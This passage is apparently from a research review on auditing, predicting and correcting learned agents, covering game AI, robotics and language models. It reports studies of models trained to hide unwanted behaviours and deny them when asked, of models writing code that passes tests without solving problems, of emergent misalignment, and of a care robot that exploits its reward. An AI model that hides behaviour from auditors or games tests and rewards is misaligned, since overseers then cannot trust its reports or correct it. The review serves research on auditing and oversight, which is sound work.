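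An AI research agent then made 78 attempts to improve the auditor over about 25 hours, and gained only one or two points over relevance patching. Zhong and colleagues point out that their auditor saw random decisions and couldn't choose which cases to try next. One that could might do much better on the complicated trees. Their models were also far smaller than current ones, and the facts came with labels, which should have made the auditor's task easier.

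### Finding a behaviour that nobody has named

In *Pando*, the auditor at least knew which decision to predict. An auditor of a general assistant may not know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 unwanted behaviours that it wouldn't admit to when asked. One version flattered users, for example, and another was sceptical of AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. An investigating agent questioned each model, made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any guess was right.

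The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text. Tools that used internal representations did less well, and their value depended on how the developers had taught the behaviour. In one group of models that had learned it from documents, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference in a comparable group that had learned it from example conversations. In the two groups that disclosed the behaviour least readily, the investigator succeeded slightly less often with the internal tools than with conversation alone.

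Some tools found good evidence that the investigator failed to use. For a model that wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem, a sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. But with the model that was sceptical of regulation, the same tool raised the success rate from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

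A success rate of 58% with ten guesses is modest. It also measures whether the investigator could name the behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues didn't check whether the name was precise enough to predict when the model would show it.

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour taught in a separate round of training may be easier to find than one that developed alongside the model's other behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 small models in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. They taught each behaviour in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. As a baseline, a language model read the models' ordinary answers on unrelated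 subjects and, in most cases, found almost no sign of the taught behaviour.

One internal tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's representations. It identified the behaviour 41% of the time on average. The average was 11% when the researchers had mixed the behaviour into the model's ordinary preference training, which is closer to how an accidental behaviour would arise. They also trained 96 more models on the outputs of teacher models that already had a behaviour. The average was 16% for those whose teachers had learned the behaviour through training. No training method was the easiest to audit across all behaviours and tools.

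These models had only about a billion weights each, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones. But the comparison is a serious problem for anyone using a benchmark score as evidence that a tool will work on a commercial model. The tools also generally did best when they could compare the model with a version from before it learned the behaviour, which a company that rents its office assistant probably doesn't have.

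### Test scores as predictions

A test result is also a description of an agent, and people use it to predict what the agent will do outside the test. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario for the model under test and other models score the outcome from 1 to 10. They gave models impossible programming tasks to see whether the models would cheat.

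The scores depended heavily on what the researchers had shown the auditing model, even though the tested models stayed the same. When the auditing model could read records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark, the average cheating score in one pairing rose from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that rise came from a short summary of the benchmark, which apparently gave the auditing model ideas for better scenarios. When it had the source code of a real program, the score in another pairing fell from 4.8 to 1.3. A developer who reported only the 1.7 would have given a poor forecast of how the same model would behave under a different auditor.

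Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect of the extra material on two other behaviours, giving in to users and complying with harmful requests. So a developer has to vary the set-up to find out which scores are more stable.

Besides testing an agent, developers often have another AI agent monitor it at work by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. But the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

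### Which descriptions have worked, and a test for the rest

Descriptions of learned models have predicted behaviour best when the decision depended on one or two labelled facts, or when the new case differed only slightly from one the auditor had seen. In these cases, past decisions were often enough to predict the next one, and a correct explanation or relevance patching added a few points. The best evidence that a longer course of action can be predicted is still the Sokoban network, whose route researchers could read from its internal map, but this was one network in one puzzle. No kind of description has yet reliably predicted behaviour that depends on many facts at once, or that nobody has thought to look for.

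Most of these experiments also tested one answer at a time. Predicting a whole run is harder because a description's errors build up over the steps, just as an agent's mistakes do. An auditor may not need to predict every action, but does need to predict the run's general course.

The goalkeeper would suit a more demanding test because its developers can replay it as often as they like. Supporters of each view would study the same trained goalkeeper for the same length of time. One group would extract rules, another would use match records, a third would fit probes, and a fourth would work from the rewards and training situations. Each group would write down its description before anyone chose the new situations, which should include attacks unlike those in training.

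A predictor would then forecast the goalkeeper's position over the next few seconds, first from the match situation alone and then with each description. The researchers would score the forecasts in situations the goalkeeper itself reached, and repeat the test on goalkeepers trained in other ways. If the rules improved the forecasts only in familiar attacks, while the probes also improved them in new ones, that would be a strong argument for looking inside the network. If neither predicted better than the match records, an auditor would do better to collect more records.

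## Whether one behaviour can be corrected without disturbing others

A correction is local if it changes an agent's behaviour only in the situations the developer chose. Checking this requires measuring how much behaviour changes in those situations and in all others.

Nobody can test every other situation, so the second measurement relies on a sample. An average over that sample can hide a loss. If a goalkeeper gets 10 points better at corners and 10 points worse at long shots, the average change is zero, so it helps to report the largest loss too.

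### Correcting the goalkeeper

The *EA SPORTS FC 25* developers have published both measurements for their goalkeeper. The old state machine moved unnaturally, had unwieldy code, and saved fewer shots than they wanted. But a game in development changes daily, so a learned replacement was only practical if they could retrain it overnight.

At first, Sestini and colleagues needed two to four days to train the goalkeeper with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method. The game was the bottleneck, because five copies running on one machine supplied about 120 decisions a second, while research simulators can supply thousands. The developers couldn't switch to a simpler simulator because the goalkeeper has to work with the rest of the game's code.

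They cut the time from four days to about 12 hours, partly by starting from recorded play of the old state machine. They also trained on short scenarios, such as one striker against the goalkeeper, because a full match contains few moments that matter to a goalkeeper. And every 100,000 steps they erased the networks and trained new ones on the stored experience before play resumed, which kept the networks from getting stuck in poor habits. (The team's 2025 paper gives a longer time, 18 to 24 hours, for the full course of training.)

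The developers reported that the new goalkeeper's save ratio was 10% higher than the old one's. In a separate test of 2,000 shots, the new goalkeeper saved 73.5%, compared with 65.6% for the state machine.

Players may still find an exploit, a weakness they can use to score again and again. Sestini and colleagues correct one as follows:

1. Designers build a training scenario from a single failure.
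2. The developers start a new network and let it play only that scenario.
3. They take half of each batch of training data from this new play and half from the stored experience of earlier training.
4. They add the new experience to the store and move on to the next failure.

A correction takes 2 to 4 hours, or 3 to 6 according to the 2025 paper. The new network starts untrained and never plays the old situations, so it has to learn them entirely from the store. When the developers drew at random from old and new experience together, instead of taking a fixed half from each, the network did worse on the failed scenario after the same amount of training.

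They corrected three failures in turn. The table shows how often the goalkeeper succeeded, with 500 attempts for each test.

| Situations | Before | After correcting failure 1 | After correcting failure 2 | After correcting failure 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last phase of the main training | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Failure 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Failure 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
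| Failure 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |

The corrections raised success on their targets by 49, 60 and 14 percentage points. The largest losses elsewhere were 14, 7 and 11 points. Performance in the main training scenarios fell by only two points, which could be chance. The store contained plenty of experience from those scenarios but probably little that resembled failure 2, which would explain why the first correction eliminated the goalkeeper's few successes in that scenario.

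The third correction raised the average of the four rows only from 54.8% to 55.2%. Sestini and colleagues consider the losses acceptable because the average still went up, and they think 14% is close to the best anyone could expect on failure 3. But they warn that repeated corrections bring diminishing returns and a growing risk of forgetting.

One likely reason is that all the old skills share half of each batch. If the store holds one entry per training step, experience of failure 2 made up about 10% of each batch during the third correction. After ten corrections of the same size, experience from each earlier correction would make up about 4%.

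The developers also keep a suite of 344 small tests and add one whenever testers find a new problem. The suite can reveal when a later correction brings an old problem back.

### Why networks forget

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on something new. A policy with just two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the goalkeeper's movement to the right is

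w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ is 1 if a striker is close and x₂ is 1 if a second striker is free on the right. With both strikers there, the goalkeeper should move 2 steps. With only the close striker, it should stay where it is. The weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, which is right for two strikers but makes the goalkeeper move 1 step for a single striker.

The developer now trains only on the single striker. In that situation x₂ is 0, so the error depends only on w₁, and training lowers w₁ to 0. The goalkeeper then correctly stays put. But the movement for two strikers also depends on w₁, so it falls from 2 steps to 1. Training doesn't correct this, because the data no longer include two strikers.

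The network had room for both skills, since w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2 gets both situations right. Training just had no reason to raise w₂. There are three common remedies:

- **Replay** puts the old situation back into the data. Training on both situations leads to the weights 0 and 2. The developer needs to have kept the old data, and replay only protects what those data cover.
- **A penalty on change** discourages the weights from moving. If the developer minimises w₁² + (w₁ − 1)², the error for one striker plus the squared change in the weight, the best w₁ is 0.5. The goalkeeper then moves half a step for one striker and 1.5 for two, so the penalty has halved both the damage and the correction.
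- **Separate sub-policies** give each situation its own weights. Training one can't alter the others, but something has to decide which one is in charge.

Developers of language models often penalise changes in a model's output instead of its weights, using the distance term in the reward objective that Bhalla and colleagues start from. That term covers only the training prompts, so behaviour on other prompts may still drift. *KLOD* (2026) applies a similar idea to correcting facts, by preserving the probabilities of outputs that the correction doesn't target.

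Sestini and colleagues favour sub-policies for games because a developer could then retrain only the faulty one. They haven't yet measured how well this prevents forgetting in the goalkeeper.

### Forcing an agent to follow rules

A developer could also try to force the right action wherever a rule applies. Liu tested a version of this on CartPole, the pole-balancing task, using rules drawn from each agent's own log. A program updated the rules every 50 runs. If a rule covered the current situation, the program blocked every action except the one the rule specified. Otherwise, the agent chose freely.

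The table compares eight ordinary agents with eight trained under rules from the same random starting points. The maximum score is 500.

| Ordinary training | Trained with rules, rules still on | Same network, rules off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 130.2 | 387.2 | 237.6 |
| 131.0 | 293.5 | 365.1 |
| 153.75 | 500.0 | 217.9 |
| 201.3 | 149.2 | 80.0 |
| 500.0 | 182.3 | 127.8 |
| 500.0 | 96.1 | 486.4 |
| 500.0 | 403.2 | 120.8 |
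| 500.0 | 161.2 | 165.4 |

With the rules on, three scores were higher than after ordinary training and five were lower. One rose from 153.75 to 500, but the network alone scored only 217.9, so much of the gain came from the rules. Another fell from 500 to 182.3. One network had learned to balance the pole almost perfectly, scoring 486.4 on its own, but it scored only 96.1 with the rules on.

The average fell from 327.0 to 271.6, but with only eight results, and such uneven ones, the difference could be due to chance. Four of the ordinary agents already had the maximum score, so the rules couldn't have improved on them. The experiment shows that a developer can't count on rules to help, but it doesn't establish that they do harm on average.

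Liu identifies two problems with the method. The first is that the agent learns nothing from a forced action. The training method, REINFORCE, adjusts the weights to raise

G × log π(a | s),

where G is the total reward that followed the action. The network gives each action a score z, and the probability of an action is exp(z) divided by the sum of exp(z) over all permitted actions. The slope of log π(a | s) with respect to the chosen action's score is 1 − π(a | s). If the agent chose an action with probability 0.6, the slope is 0.4, so a good result makes the action more likely next time.

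If the program permits only one action, that action's probability is exp(z)/exp(z) = 1 whatever the weights are. Its logarithm is therefore always 0, and so is the slope. The step adds nothing to the update, whether it turned out well or badly. The rules left only one action in between 37% and 74% of training steps.

The second problem is that the program counts the actions a rule forces as evidence for that rule. Suppose an agent pushed right on 8 of its first 10 visits to a situation, which is enough for the program to create a rule. If the program then forces it to push right on the next 90 visits, the log shows 98 pushes to the right out of 100, even if pushing left would have been better. On average, 68% of the observations behind the final rules came from forced actions. Across all eight agents, the program never withdrew a rule or changed the action a rule required.

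### When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can change its answers on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, an experiment described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). The model then gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and 6% of the time on a set of 48. When the team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the apparent purpose of the examples mattered as well as their content.

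Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause it. They then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out any test item on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

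shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen3.8's result may be low because the fine-tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture.

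For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models hardly changed. That is reassuring for a developer who corrects a model with good examples. The risk comes from unnoticed flaws in the examples, such as the invented links that Bhalla and colleagues found in some of Dolci's preferred answers.

The measured spread also depends on which questions are asked. On average across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code led to no misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions, but it shifted discrimination by 0.18. A developer who used only those eight questions would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

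Researchers disagree about why misalignment spreads beyond the narrow task a model is trained on. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews several explanations, including the argument that broad misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to avoid the spread by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and misalignment spread less.

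Nadaf argues that fine-tuning strengthens a reckless character that the model could already represent. He located the corresponding directions in a 14-billion-weight model and blocked them throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so blocking the directions stopped the training from working instead of limiting its effects to that behaviour. Nadaf studied only one model, and in his fine-tuning runs, unlike in Betley's experiment, training on insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than training on the same code presented as teaching material.

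### Side effects of steering

Activation steering can also affect behaviour that nobody meant to change. The added vector shifts the reading of every feature whose weights are not at right angles to it. In the earlier example with two numbers, the vector was (0.6, 0.8), so adding it would raise the reading of a second feature with weights (1, 0) by 0.6.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how often steering one behaviour also changes others. They steered about 50 behaviours, one at a time, in each of three open models, and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour changed about 22 to 33 others. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths that kept the text readable, compared with about 0.007 for steering in random directions. Most side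 effects were small, but the largest exceeded one point.

The side effects were also often asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two steering directions is the same whichever one a developer uses, so it can't explain this asymmetry. Similarity between directions accounted for at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

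Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how later layers transform the added vector. In 68% to 78% of cases, they correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease, without steering the model. A developer could use these predictions to choose which behaviours to test first.

### Editing one fact at a time

In model editing, a developer tries to correct a single fact, such as who runs a company, by changing the weights that produce the model's answer. Even such a small edit can affect other behaviour. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that single edits with a method called ROME reduced a locality score for Llama-3.1-8B from 56.7 to 23.4.

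Damage to a model builds up over repeated edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that two prominent methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, failed after 2,000 edits in a row. The new facts no longer stuck, and the model's general language ability dropped sharply. Editing still worked with 10,000 edits when they were all calculated together.

The usual tests can miss this damage. They check whether the new fact appears, whether it survives rephrasing, and whether unrelated answers stay the same (locality). In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in each of five combinations of model and method. Three of the edited models fell to the level of guessing on a general knowledge test, even though every edit had succeeded and the locality test showed no problem.

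In another experiment, Anand measured how strongly the model preferred its own remembered answer to a conflicting one in a document. After 1,000 edits, the general knowledge score hadn't changed, but the strength of this preference varied 36% less from fact to fact. Anand interprets this as a weaker ability to decide which documents to believe.

Methods that confine the change to a separate store have been better at leaving other behaviour intact. *MedKIT* (2026) reports that MEMIT and AlphaEdit changed many neighbouring medical facts, while three methods that add a memory to the model left those facts almost unchanged. One of the three still reduced the model's general competence by about 10%. *EngramEdit* (2026) changes only stored entries for particular short sequences of words, and its model kept over 96% of its score on general tasks after 5,000 edits.

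### Which kinds of correction stay local

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of intervention for getting a model to express a chosen concept in its answers. The table shows some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from 2024. Both measures range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in expressing the concept | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, four other languages |
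| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| A-PSR, a steering method with learned strength | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Steering with a simple difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

Prompting disturbed the answers least relative to its effect. Yang and colleagues also combined eleven measures of side effects, including mathematical ability, social bias and resistance to misuse. In both models they tested, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects. Stronger steering generally made the side effects worse. The table covers only 13 concepts for full fine-tuning and 50 for the other methods, so the figures for full fine-tuning are less certain.

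No single experiment covers the other interventions, but the results suggest an order from most to least local. Editing a leaf of a behaviour tree comes first because the designer can read from the tree when the leaf runs, although indirect effects are still possible. Add-on memories have also stayed fairly local. Fine-tuning with replay protects behaviour in the situations covered by the stored data but can badly damage it in others. Long series of direct edits to shared weights have the worst record of disturbing other behaviour.

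The most local methods apply a change only under an explicit condition, such as a closed door or a particular sequence of words. Such a condition is much harder to write for the email agent. A correction that applies only when an email contains confidential details needs a reliable way to recognise them, and the agent may have sent the email because it lacked one.

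## What designers and end users can change themselves

Even when a correction affects only the behaviour it targets, the person who wants it may be unable to make it. A game designer who dislikes how the goalkeeper moves usually can't retrain it, and neither can a player at home. To change an agent, a person needs something they can adjust, an effect they can see, results soon enough to try again, and a way to undo the change.

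| What someone can change | Who can usually do it | When the effect shows | How to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Anyone who uses the agent | At once | Withdraw the instruction |
| Setting, such as a fighting style | Designers, and players if the developers allow it | At once | Restore the old setting |
| Behaviour tree | Designers, with engineers writing new leaves | On the next run | Load the earlier tree |
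| Demonstrations | Anyone who can work the recording equipment | Usually after retraining | Load the old weights, or retrain without the demonstration |
| Reward or training situations | Developers | After hours or days | Load the old weights |

Loading old weights also discards any later improvements. Instructions can be harder to undo than they look, because an agent may store something in its memory that keeps affecting its answers, as Hagar's one-sentence notes did.

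### Game designers and their engineers

For *Its Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (2020), Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann interviewed 17 people who made characters for commercial games. Seven worked at large studios, four at independent studios and six in industrial research labs. Seven of the 17 stressed that designers need control over how characters behave.

A readable behaviour tree gives a designer little control if the important decisions are inside its leaves, which are blocks of code. At one studio that put most of the important logic there, a designer working on enemies in a shooter could reorder the blocks but had to ask an engineer to write a new one or add a setting.

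Having many settings didn't solve the problem either. Some studios used utility systems, which score each possible action with a formula and pick the highest-scoring one. One engineer warned that anyone who changed one number without adjusting the related ones would soon accidentally cause dangerous behaviour. Another said changes often had no immediately visible effect.

Reinforcement learning made designers wait longer. One designer waited days for the result of each training run, and an engineer's game ran so slowly that a useful run would have taken a couple of weeks. Three interviewees said they couldn't predict an agent's behaviour from graphs of its training. A suspiciously high score could mean the agent had found an exploit, so people had to watch it play.

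Jacob and colleagues found their interviewees through referrals and spoke to no creative directors, so the counts don't show how common these problems were. Training has become faster since then, and Electronic Arts can now correct its goalkeeper within hours. But in 2026 Sestini and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, nobody had addressed the lack of an authoring tool for shaping the qualitative behaviour of learned characters. It's also unclear whether designers would do best by giving demonstrations, comparing pairs of behaviours or adjusting rewards. Sestini and colleagues think that experts who aren't skilled coders, such as professional goalkeepers, can define a reward, although a goal like "authentic" is hard to put into a formula.

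An earlier prototype from the same company, described in *Towards Interactive Training of Non-Player Characters in Video Games* (Borovikov, Harder and colleagues, 2019), came close to such a tool for one skill. A person could take over a character during play and show it what to do. The program turned each demonstration into a small model of which actions had followed which situations. To choose an action, it consulted the newest model first and went back to older ones if that model didn't cover the situation. New demonstrations therefore overrode old ones, and a designer could in principle undo one by deleting its model.

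After about 40 seconds of demonstration in a shooter, the character could usually approach and attack an opponent without extra hand-written logic. But Borovikov and colleagues measured how often the program found an action for the current situation, not how well the character fought.

### Gestures that look natural and gestures that fit

A learned model can produce movement that looks human but doesn't suit the character. If the model learned from a lively speaker, its sweeping gestures will be wrong for a shy character.

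In *Style-Controllable Speech-Driven Gesture Synthesis Using Normalising Flows*, Alexanderson, Henter and colleagues (2020) trained a model to generate gestures from speech, one pose at a time, using 244 minutes of one actor talking. Like Greenwood's model of head movements, it samples its output, so an animator can generate several versions and pick one.

To give animators more direct control, the researchers measured four properties of the recorded movement: the height of the right hand, the speed of the hands, how far they reached from the body, and how closely they mirrored each other. Measuring these did not require anyone to label the recordings. The researchers averaged each property over four seconds and trained a separate model for each, with the average as an extra input. Such models tend to make little use of this input because the previous poses already predict the next one well,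 so the researchers hid some of the previous poses during training.

They then tested each setting at a low, middle and high value (the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles in the recordings). The spread of the gestures around each value was mostly smaller than the gap between values, so the settings worked. Control over reach was especially precise. Gestures varied more when the hands were meant to stay low, possibly because the actor rarely kept his hands low for long.

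Online raters scored clips from 1 to 5 for how human the movement looked. Of the 12 combinations of property and value, only high symmetry scored significantly lower than the model without style control. At the middle values, the four models with style control averaged between 3.61 and 3.72, compared with 3.69 without it. The margins of error were about a quarter of a point, so the study could have missed a small drop in ratings.

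The raters didn't judge whether a character seemed shy or confident. Other research has linked the speed, height and reach of gestures to the personality people perceive, but a designer still has to translate "shy" into numbers.

Newer evidence suggests that people don't fully agree on what looks natural. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for whether the robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 for whether it had done so naturally. Two raters provide only weak evidence, but their disagreement suggests that an average naturalness score can't replace the judgement of a designer who has a particular character in mind.

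### Writing a behaviour tree

Behaviour trees are readable, but writing one takes practice. In *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to program a simulated robot with a drag-and-drop editor. Most were engineering or computing students or professional software developers. Participants watched a five-minute video, practised for five minutes, and then had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: stacking cubes, laying a table and sorting rubbish.

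Each participant did one task by hand, one with an AI assistant, and one with a version of the assistant that lacked a component. The assistant used a language model to turn a typed goal into conditions, a planner to build a tree, and a search program to improve the tree in simulation.

| Who wrote the tree | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Person alone | 30 |
| Person with an assistant that lacked the language model | 40 |
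| Person with an assistant that lacked the planner | 43 |
| Assistant alone, after a person had set the goal | 88 |
| Person with the full assistant | 91 |

A tree that does nothing scores 0, and the best result any participant achieved scores 100. The score also penalises large trees and wasted movement, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that people solved 30% of the tasks.

After setting the goal, people added only about three points to what the assistant achieved alone. The difference was statistically significant, but its small size suggests that for simple tasks people contribute mainly by setting the robot's goal.

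Participants could also lock parts of the tree to stop the assistant changing them, but in 46 of 120 sessions nobody did so. Some people rejected a suggestion that solved the task and then failed to find a solution themselves. One wrote, "When AI gives a bad advice, you don't trust it again."

### Correcting a robot by showing and telling

People can show a robot what to do without programming, but their success depends heavily on the equipment. In *DexDirect* (2026), ten people recorded demonstrations of five tasks with three systems, spending the same amount of time with each. They made 481 successful demonstrations by guiding the robot's arm directly, compared with 151 and 28 with the other two systems. With the worst system, nobody managed to wipe a whiteboard or type on a keyboard, partly because the robot responded with a delay. The same people succeeded with a better system, so the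 failures came largely from the equipment.

Long tasks need repeated corrections. In *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)²* (2025), 16 people, 14 of them new to this kind of teaching, marked key points while they demonstrated a task. They could then let the robot repeat the task up to a chosen point before taking over to correct the part that had gone wrong. Some still needed more than four rounds. One person had marked too few key points, so the robot strayed too far from the path and that person had to start again.

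People may also not see whether a robot has learned from them. For *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 non-experts corrected a robot by taking over its controls in a two-hour session. Fine-tuning would have taken too long during the session, so the researchers used a policy already fine-tuned on experts' data. Participants could see the robot move differently while they held the controls, but not how it would behave after learning from their own corrections.

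Typing a correction takes less equipment. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people typed corrections to teach a robot arm preferences such as keeping coffee away from electronics. The researchers chose the preferences beforehand, so the study tests whether people can communicate a preference they are given, which is easier than working out their own. Participants watched the robot in simulation because some of the methods being compared made the arm move erratically.

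In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), the system writes corrections such as "grasp the cup from the top" into a file of skills, which it can reuse in later tasks. A person can read and delete a sentence in a file much more easily than a change to a network's weights.

A robot might also make teaching easier by stating what it doesn't understand. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) tested this, but participants tended to report less work when the robot only showed them how it planned to do the task. The tasks were too easy to establish which approach makes teaching easier.

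### Writing a reward

Rewards are the most powerful of these controls, and even experts often get them wrong. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people experienced in reinforcement learning a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was meant to spend as many steps as possible fed, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Participants chose the learning method and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

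Of the 30 experts, 16 (53%) submitted rewards that led to the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts. One gave these rewards per step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Fed | −0.35 | 1 |

The ranking looks sensible, but the best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, which earns about 0.3 per step. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On average, the agent walks about six steps before it either becomes thirsty or arrives, and earns 0.3 for each. It then has to walk the same distance back to the water, at −1 per step. It has a 39% chance of reaching the food before it becomes thirsty, and if it does, it eats for about ten steps at 1 point each. The whole trip earns about

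1.8 − 6.1 + 3.9 = −0.4,

so the agent does better by staying at the water. If the food were only three steps away, the trip would earn about 0.4 per step and the agent would go. Someone who tested the reward only in an easy layout could therefore miss the mistake.

Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the experts chose rewards by judging how good each situation was on its own, although the agent maximises total reward over time. A simpler reward of 1 for being fed and 0 otherwise would have worked with every available learning method, but 97% of the experts added other rewards.

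Trial and error also led many experts to fit their final reward too closely to the learning method they were using. Of 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that worked much better with at least one standard learning method.

Better feedback helps. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. An expert had watched pairs of landing attempts and picked the better one in each. All the participants could see how many points their reward gave to each attempt. Six of them also saw a summary score, which, if there are no ties, is

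(pairs where the reward agrees with the expert − pairs where it disagrees) / all pairs.

If the reward agrees on 12 of 15 pairs, for example, the score is 9/15 = 0.6. The score updated after every change, so participants could get feedback without training an agent. Agents trained on the final rewards of participants who saw the score landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. With groups this small, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants who saw the score also reported less mental effort, but they still made 44 adjustments on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

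People with no background in AI can also write simple rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of agents doing three simple tasks, such as moving a suitcase, and asked them to specify the same behaviour as a goal and as a reward. For a goal, participants listed the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they gave points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true. Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards.

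Most mistakes in the goals came from listing facts that were true only partway through the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", when the robot had put it down by the end. The researchers then changed the videos to highlight facts that became false. With five new participants, 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct. The original result therefore reflected the display as well as people's ability. Most people still found goals easier to write than rewards.

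The 47% for these beginners isn't comparable to the 47% of experts whose rewards worked in every layout. The beginners had to reproduce one fixed sequence of actions, while the experts' rewards had to work in 12 layouts with an element of chance.

Language models can now write and revise rewards, but someone still has to check the resulting behaviour. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared several systems that do this. In one simulated task, a care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In tests with humanoid robots, nine of 67 trained policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and raters found all nine unnatural.

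### Who should be able to change the learning process

Some people would let end users change what an agent learns from as well as its settings, because users know what they want and have to live with the result. If only developers can make changes, users have to wait for a developer who may have other priorities, as the game designers waited for their engineers. Others would leave these changes to developers because the changes could be unsafe or affect other people, and users may lack the skill to make them.

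The evidence on whether experts help robots better than novices do is mixed. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), 118 novices and 46 experts responded to robots' requests for help. When both groups dealt with the same request, the experts' odds of success were 2.1 times as high. The gap was largest for repairing hardware and smallest for fetching objects, so whether to rely on experts depends on the task. The difference between the two groups' overall success rates per person wasn't statistically significant.

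Many of the novices' difficulties in the other studies came from poor tools. People recorded 17 times as many successful demonstrations with the best system in *DexDirect* as with the worst, and a change to the videos greatly improved the goals in Rani and colleagues' study. Experts also made serious mistakes when writing rewards, so a developer's qualifications are a poor substitute for testing the agent.

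Safety is a better reason for limits. The care robot's reward seemed successful because the robot scored well on it. A user who saw only the score might have accepted the reward, but so could a developer. A fixed limit on the robot's force, which neither the user's settings nor further training could override, would protect the patient from either person's mistake.

The effects on other people depend on who shares the agent. A player who makes the goalkeeper easier to beat in a private match affects nobody else, but the same change in an online match would affect the opponent. One of the game makers Jacob and colleagues interviewed had learned from experience that characters trained to imitate players without safeguards could become toxic. This had improved reviews at first but made players' feedback worse in the long run.

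*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy report on reinforcement learning, warns that an agent exploiting its reward may also affect the people around it in unpredictable ways. None of the user studies tested this by letting end users retrain an agent that other people then used, so the argument relies on examples and reasoning.

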